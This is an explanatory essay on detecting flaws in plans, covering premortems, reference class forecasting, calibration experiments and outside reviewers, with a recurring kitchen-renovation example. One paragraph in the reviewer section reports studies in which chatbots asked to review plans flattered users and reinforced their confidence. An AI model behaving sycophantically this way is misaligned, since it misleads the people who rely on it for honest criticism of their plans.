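Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reasoning looks solid, so a reader thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, the reader puts the chance of the catastrophe at still only one in a thousand. The chance that the report is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway is almost exactly one in a billion. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one thousandth of one thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

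A one in a thousand chance of error is a fair assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as the leading ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite studies finding that hospital staff get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on the arithmetic.

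"Probing the Improbable" suggests looking for flaws separately in the theory, the model and the calculation. Suppose an engineer works out that the family's new beam has a one in a million chance of failing. The theory of how beams bend has perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance of being inadequate here, and the arithmetic might be wrong one time in 1,000. The model is the weakest part, because the engineer assumes that the beam's ends will rest on sound brick, and that might be false one time in 100. The chance of a flaw somewhere is about 1.1 percent, mostly because of the brick. If one beam in 100 fails when the reasoning is flawed, the beam's overall risk of failing is about 1 in 9,000. Having someone check the brick would reduce the family's risk far more than making the calculation more precise.

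When a report estimates a chance of one in a billion, allowing for a flaw in the report pushes the estimate up, because almost any other value is larger. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that for ordinary probabilities, a flaw could just as well make the report's figure too high. The correction is therefore only worth making when the estimate is tiny and the stakes are enormous. It might change an estimate of 10 percent to 10.001 percent, which is too small a difference to matter.

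The rule's weakness is that it depends on the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong, and there is usually no evidence for that number. In the example, a reader who put it at one in a million instead of one in a thousand would end up with two in a billion. The report's careful calculation hardly affects the answer, which is the product of two guesses. Physicists ran into this problem with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number. That doesn't make the collider dangerous, because a flaw in a safety argument is not evidence that the danger exists.

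Sometimes it is better not to put a number on this chance. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, use the history of speed-of-light measurements to argue that looking for sources of uncertainty is useful even if it doesn't produce a number. Asking what could be wrong with the beam calculation leads the engineer to check the brick, whether or not 1 in 100 was a good guess.

A better way to reduce the risk is to find another argument that reaches the same conclusion by a different route. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the estimate falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. If the second argument has a one in ten chance of sharing a flaw in the first, because both rely on the same textbook, the estimate falls only to about one in ten million.

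## What helps planners find flaws before they act

A family that estimates its plan still has five flaws can set aside some money, but it still doesn't know where to look for them. Researchers have tested several ways to find flaws. Most of the tests measure whether people became less confident, because confidence is easy to measure. Few measure whether people found more flaws, and fewer still measure whether the work then went better.

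The Behavioural Insights Team's guide *Stay calibrated* (2025) argues that naming hundreds of thinking errors doesn't reliably help people make better decisions. It proposes judging every remedy by whether it improves calibration, meaning how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. By that standard, a remedy fails if it lowers the confidence of someone who was right to be confident.

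### Reasons against, and missing facts

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, asked 73 volunteers two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers answered ten questions in the usual way. For ten more, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer and rated how strong each reason was, which took about three minutes a question. Their confidence then matched their accuracy much more closely, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they were at least 90 percent sure of. According to Walters and colleagues, the volunteers got 69.7 percent of answers right when they listed reasons, against 62.9 percent when they did not.

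In a quicker version, Koriat and his colleagues had another 200 people choose an answer and then write one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason for the answer made no difference, presumably because people were already thinking of such reasons. Writing a reason against it improved calibration, though by less than the full table had. Writing one of each helped so little that the difference could be chance, and the objections were often weak, some only qualifying the supporting reason.

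A family that lists pros and cons may therefore gain less than one that lists only the cons. Leaving out the pros will probably be hard. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people they had asked for objections, because those people wrote only or mostly supporting reasons.

In Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, people's confidence in an answer rose with the total strength of the reasons they listed for it (a correlation of 0.56) but was unrelated to the strength of their reasons against it (0.00). The researchers suggest that having to produce objections makes people less sure in general, but that they still use their supporting reasons to decide which answers to be surest of. A family might write "the wall may hold up the bedroom" next to "the cabinets may look dated", feel a little less sure of the whole plan, and take the wall no more seriously than the cabinets.

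Walters and colleagues tested a different prompt, "consider the unknowns". They first asked 134 students to list the reasons for their confidence on three trivia questions and rate each reason from 1 (completely known) to 7 (completely unknown). Each extra point towards "unknown" was associated with about 4 points less overconfidence. This doesn't show that considering unknowns reduces overconfidence, since feeling unsure may itself lead people to mention unknowns.

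The researchers ran two experiments. In one, 254 students answered eight questions with four possible answers each. Some had to write down two pieces of missing information that would help, such as "I don't know what a CX-5 is" for a question about car engines. Others wrote two reasons in favour of answers they had rejected, an older prompt known as "consider the alternative". The rest got no prompt. In the other, 250 adults answered ten two-choice questions without a prompt, then ten more with one of the two prompts. The researchers drew these questions at random because the students' questions might have been unusually hard, which can make people look overconfident.

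| | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **254 students** | | | |
| No prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 |
| Consider the alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 |
| Consider the unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 |
| **250 adults** | | | |
| Before considering the alternative | 68.0% | 63.5% | 4.5 |
| After | 66.0% | 62.6% | 3.4 |
| Before considering the unknowns | 67.8% | 62.3% | 5.5 |
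| After | 62.8% | 62.0% | 0.8 |

Walters and colleagues' claim that their prompt is more effective than the older one holds for confidence, but the evidence is weaker for overconfidence. The students' overconfidence scores of 15.5 and 17.2 under the two prompts are too close to tell apart, and the difference between the adults' drops of 4.7 and 1.1 points could be due to chance. Nearly half of the students' fall from 23.5 to 15.5 also came from getting more questions right, and that improvement could itself be due to chance. Listing unknowns lowered confidence by 4 or 5 points in both experiments, which is the most consistent result.

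The prompt also lowered confidence mostly where confidence was too high. The adults' overconfidence fell from 15.3 to 6.8 points on subjects where they were normally overconfident, such as the calories in food, but barely changed on other subjects. This difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It matters because a prompt that lowered confidence on every subject would make people underconfident where they had not been overconfident.

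Walters and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt helps people notice only the unknowns they can call to mind, which include the width of the front door but not the asbestos. The prompt is most useful when people can then find out what they have listed as unknown. A family that writes "we don't know what the bedroom floor rests on", for example, can ring an engineer. The experiments could not test this benefit, because people answering trivia questions can't look things up.

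Practice helps within a narrow range. Koriat and colleagues mention a training course of 11 sessions, each with 200 questions and feedback on calibration. Almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback, and it did not carry over to tasks with different content. The trainees may mostly have learned to give lower confidence ratings.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

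A premortem is a meeting in which planners imagine that the plan has failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who made it popular, describes the steps in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, especially reasons they would normally keep quiet about. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason each until the lists run out. Afterwards the manager reviews the reasons and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

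In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners. A man who had been silent throughout a long opening meeting said in the premortem that the program would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already written a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another example, someone pointed out in the premortem that a company review was coming up and that there was no time to prepare for it. Nobody had mentioned this during a 90-minute meeting.

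In both cases, somebody in the room already knew about the flaw. The procedure suits that problem well because a fact that one person has written down no longer competes for time with facts that everybody knows, and the person does not have to interrupt an enthusiastic discussion to raise it.

Klein's only scientific support was a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study instead found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might. Nobody assessed whether the reasons were any good. If the family goes from ten reasons to thirteen, the extra three could all be versions of "the builder was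 late".

In 2010 Klein, Elizabeth Veinott and a colleague had 178 students evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu. According to Collins, a premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Nobody knew how well the plan would have worked, so the study can't show which group's confidence was more accurate.

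Later student experiments were smaller. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott showed 53 students an email telling them to change their university password within five days. Imagining that this plan had failed lowered confidence more than imagining that it had succeeded or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, those who did the premortem in groups lost no more confidence than those who did it alone. Little can go wrong in a plan to change a password, so it is hard to learn much from these experiments about more complex plans, such as those for a kitchen.

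The best evidence that premortems find flaws comes from an experiment, described by Collins, with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Darrell Gallop and two colleagues put them in teams of four to six and trained each team in either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Every team had 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project that had run into unforeseen trouble. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, proposed better changes to the plan, and named more of the risks that the real project's planners had missed.

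With 101 people, there can only have been about 17 to 25 teams, or roughly ten for each technique. In the abstract of *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop reports that the premortem did better in "three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests it did not do better in all of them. Experienced engineers could also have foreseen the surprises, so these were retrievable unknowns, like the family's front door.

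Field reports on premortems are favourable, but they come from people who already liked the method. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run American government nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site and recommended the technique to others.

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer are less enthusiastic about the method in *Problems with Premortems*. They ran three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem, in which they imagined that things had gone badly and listed at least two reasons. Others imagined that things had gone well, imagined an outcome that could be good or bad, or did nothing. Imagining failure lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people blamed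 their imagined failures more often on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. When they had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research, the premortem group did no more than the others.

This is a fair warning about the mental exercise, but less so about Klein's meeting, because the participants worked alone, with no manager to go through their reasons and change the plan. The health goals are a fairer test than the basketball playoffs, because people have some control over whether they exercise and fans have none over the playoffs. A family could guard against the problem by writing, next to each imagined cause of failure, something it can do about that cause this week. Next to "the tiler fell ill", which looks like bad luck, it could write "get a second tiler's number".

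There is a little evidence that premortems improve people's later performance. In one study, 52 army cadets carried out six timed field exercises in teams, half of them after a premortem and half after the army's standard check of a plan. They committed fewer fouls after the premortem and spent no longer on planning.

### Adding what similar projects needed

In reference class forecasting, the planner collects similar past projects, works out how far each one exceeded its estimate, and raises the new estimate by enough to have covered the overruns on most of them. This increase, called an uplift, doesn't require anyone to foresee what will go wrong.

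Suppose the family estimates that its kitchen will cost $30,000, then asks the ten households on its street how far over budget their kitchens went. The answers, in percent, are −5, 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 110. Five of the ten went over by 15 percent or less, so for an even chance of staying within budget the family should plan for $34,500. Eight went over by 40 percent or less, so for an 80 percent chance it should plan for $42,000. If the $30,000 already includes $2,000 for surprises, the family should take that out first, or it will count them twice.

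Britain's Department for Transport adopted uplifts of this kind in 2004, using Flyvbjerg's data. For railways, the uplift was 40 percent for an even chance of staying within budget and 57 percent for an 80 percent chance. That year, reviewers applied these uplifts to a tram line planned for Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added their own allowance, making about £320 million. The uplifts raised the basic cost to £357 million for an even chance and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. The city eventually paid £776 million for a shortened route made from parts of two planned lines.

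The promoters' estimate was clearly too low, and the uplifted one probably was too, though the line that opened was not the one they had costed. A single tram line can't show whether the method works, because some projects are expected to exceed an 80 percent budget. A better test would be to collect many projects with such budgets and check whether about four in five stayed within them. On a smaller scale, the students who had to connect their past record to their next assignment were no longer too optimistic on average.

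A weaker form of the same approach is to tell people how often others have failed. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) describes an experiment in which researchers told some people, before they built a spreadsheet, what percentage of earlier participants had got the same one wrong. *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) summarises similar work by Panko, who showed participants evidence that spreadsheet builders are overconfident. The participants became less overconfident and slightly more accurate.

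*Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) recommends the outside view for checking other people's forecasts. It suits this purpose because a reviewer can see that an estimate is far below the usual cost without understanding the design. It also gives the reviewer a starting point other than the plan. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) argues that planners of large projects mistake the plan for a realistic forecast and then adjust it too little.

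Choosing the class is the hard part. Suppose the two households that removed a wall were the ones that went 60 and 110 percent over. If the family counts only those two, it should expect to pay between $48,000 and $63,000. If it counts all ten, $42,000 looks safe. No formula determines which class to use, and anyone who wants a low figure can find a reason why the project resembles the cheap ones. It helps if someone other than the planner chooses the class, before anyone has calculated the budget it would produce.

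A reference class can also go out of date, or fail to fit in a way nobody has noticed. Economists and machine learning specialists had earlier experiments to go on when they predicted how much time AI would save a group of experienced programmers, but AI slowed the programmers down.

An uplift covers every kind of unknown, including problems no surveyor has heard of, as long as they caused trouble at about the same rate in past projects. But it doesn't identify any flaws, so the $42,000 the family set aside can pay to remove asbestos dust from the house only after they have breathed it.

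### Someone who did not make the plan

Planners can find out what they have never learned only from other people or from an unpleasant surprise. An outside reviewer is useful mainly because their gaps in knowledge differ from the planner's, so planners should choose reviewers for what they know. For example, a family planning a kitchen renovation would get more help from a surveyor who has seen a hundred kitchens of the same age than from a cousin who is good at arguing.

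The reviewer should also form a view before hearing the planner's. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* describes an experiment in which a house's listing price influenced estate agents' valuations, though the agents unanimously said they had not taken it into account. A surveyor who reads "six weeks, $30,000" at the top of the page may likewise be drawn towards those figures without noticing. So the family could first show the surveyor the room and ask what they would check before anyone knocked the wall down. The family should then hand over the two sheets, because some flaws, such as a missing delivery date, are visible only in the plan.

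If there are two reviewers, they should work separately and then compare lists. Otherwise one may follow the other, and the overlap between their lists will no longer indicate how many flaws are left. It also matters that reviewers have no stake in the result. A builder who will get the job if the plan goes ahead knows plenty about walls but has a reason to play down the beam. Finally, the reviewer needs a way to reach whoever decides. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had the right knowledge and the right opinion, but the officials responsible for the launch never heard from them.

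Some groups appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the favoured option. Walters and colleagues list this among the methods that reduce overconfidence. They add that arguing for a specific alternative may persuade people better than telling them they are missing information.

In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups in which someone sincerely disagreed with groups in which someone had been assigned to play devil's advocate. Sincere disagreement led to more and better solutions. In related work, they found that people facing an appointed critic tended to think of more arguments for their original view. Perhaps people take an objection less seriously when they know the critic doesn't believe it, or feel that they have been fair to the other side just by listening.

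This suggests looking for someone who already has doubts before appointing someone to invent them. A premortem is one way to do this. It asks everyone for objections, so sincere ones can come up along with the rest. An appointed critic may still be better than none, particularly for a couple who both want the wall gone. But being sincere does not make a critic more knowledgeable.

Many people now ask chatbots to look over their plans, but chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that flattery from a chatbot made people more convinced that they were right. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried a version of Wason's number problem. Of those who worked with an ordinary chatbot, 5.9 percent found the rule, and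 the group became slightly surer of their answers. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5 percent found it, and the group's confidence fell steeply. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that flattering advice did not push people to extremes. Across 30 kinds of decision and 1,500 people, those who began with opposite leanings ended up closer together after consulting a chatbot than without one, though they also became more confident. In *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?* (Wang and Liu, 2025), 14 people who planned long-term goals with ChatGPT often found its plans generic or idealised, and wanted it to admit that a plan might fail.

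### Trying part of it first

A planner can also find a flaw by doing a small piece of the plan early, while mistakes are easy to fix. The family could carry a cardboard box the size of the fridge through the front door. An engineer could cut a small hole in the ceiling and see what the bedroom floor rests on.

Whether a test looks worthwhile depends on how likely the planner thinks trouble is. Suppose the engineer charges $300, and learning about the beam now rather than after the ceiling cracks would save the family $10,000. If the family thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the wall carries weight, the visit is worth $3,000 on average. If the family is 98 percent sure that the wall is safe, the visit is worth only $200, so it makes sense not to pay for it. An overconfident planner can therefore skip the test that would have exposed the mistake, and justify the decision with arithmetic.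 So it makes sense to choose some tests from a list that other people have drawn up, such as the checks a surveyor makes on every house, whatever the planner's own estimate of the risk.

A trial, unlike a prompt, can reveal a flaw that nobody has thought of. People could notice the Millennium Bridge swaying without knowing that crowds can make footbridges sway. But the trial has to resemble the real thing in the ways that matter, and the planner may not know what those are. A few dozen volunteers could have walked across the bridge without making it sway, because that takes a larger crowd.

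A trial also helps only if the flaw shows up during it. If the family chisels up one tile as an experiment, the tile will come up cleanly and the trial will look like a success, because asbestos dust has no smell and does its harm years later. Such a trial is worse than useless, because it exposes someone to the dust and makes the family more confident in their plan.

Staged commitment extends the idea to the whole plan. The family pays for the work in parts and decides after each part whether to go on. It might have the wall examined before ordering cabinets, and order the cabinets before hiring the tiler. This limits the loss from any flaw that turns up between stages, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. However, a builder who might lose the second half of a job will charge more for the first, and waiting for decisions slows the work.

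Splitting a plan into stages helps only people who are prepared to stop. Kahneman's textbook team carried on after hearing how similar teams had fared, and half of the inventors carried on despite reliable advice to give up. The family will judge more calmly now than after spending half of the money, so it should write down now what would make it stop, for example "if the beam costs more than $5,000, we keep two rooms".

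Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, described an informal exercise in 2024 that gives people practice at finding flaws quickly. He uses the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which players change the rules by pushing words around the screen. Before making their first move, players have to study a level, write out a complete solution and note how sure they are of it. They then find out within minutes whether the plan works. Arnold noticed that players who were stuck tended to adopt whatever assumption would make a solution possible, and then treat it as true.

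He ran no control group, and nobody knows whether people who get better at the game get better at planning anything else. Calibration training fails to carry over to different content, which is a reason to doubt that they do. But the exercise gives prompt feedback, whereas most planners find out how good a plan was months later, if at all, and by then they have forgotten how sure they were and why. A written solution also makes it harder for them to claim afterwards that they had half expected the problem.

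### What doubt costs

These remedies all take time, and some discourage people. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about premortems on government strategy, warn that participants may use the exercise to drag out the process or water down the plan in a futile attempt to remove every risk, though a plan with very little risk may also achieve very little. They also worry that news of a premortem could leak and weaken support for the strategy, so they have held theirs quietly, with a trusted group and no written record. This avoids embarrassment, but it means nobody can check later whether the participants foresaw what went wrong.

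Lower confidence doesn't have to change what people do. Suppose a venture costs $30,000 and returns $100,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It breaks even at a 30 percent chance of success. An entrepreneur whose estimate drops from 80 to 60 percent after a premortem should still go ahead, and will now know what to watch for. Doubt does harm when it makes someone put the chance of success below the break-even point when it is really above it, or when someone can't start without feeling nearly certain.

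People usually defend optimism by arguing that those who expect to succeed try harder and give up later, so their confidence helps them succeed. In 2015 the psychologists Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Don Moore tested this belief and found that optimistic people did persist for longer, but their performance improved less than other people had expected. Persisting is also not always good, as the inventors found out.

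The experiments on premortems do not suggest that doubt makes people give up. In the studies by Gandhi and colleagues, people who had imagined failure did no more to improve their results, but there was no sign that they did less. In the flu experiment, students regained much of their lost confidence once they had thought of solutions. Losing confidence seems to do little harm when there is still time to fix what caused the loss.

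People in the experiments by Tenney and colleagues recommended optimism more for someone carrying out a decision than for someone still making it. This is reasonable, since doubts are easiest to act on before anyone has ordered the cabinets, and once the wall is down the family needs to get on with the work. But the family still needs some doubt at that stage. The control-room crews who settled on a wrong diagnosis were also getting on with the work, and it was newcomers who noticed the mistake. A family can keep working and still check for flaws by setting a few dates in advance, such as the day the wall comes down and the day the first tiles come up, for someone who has not been living with the project to come and look.
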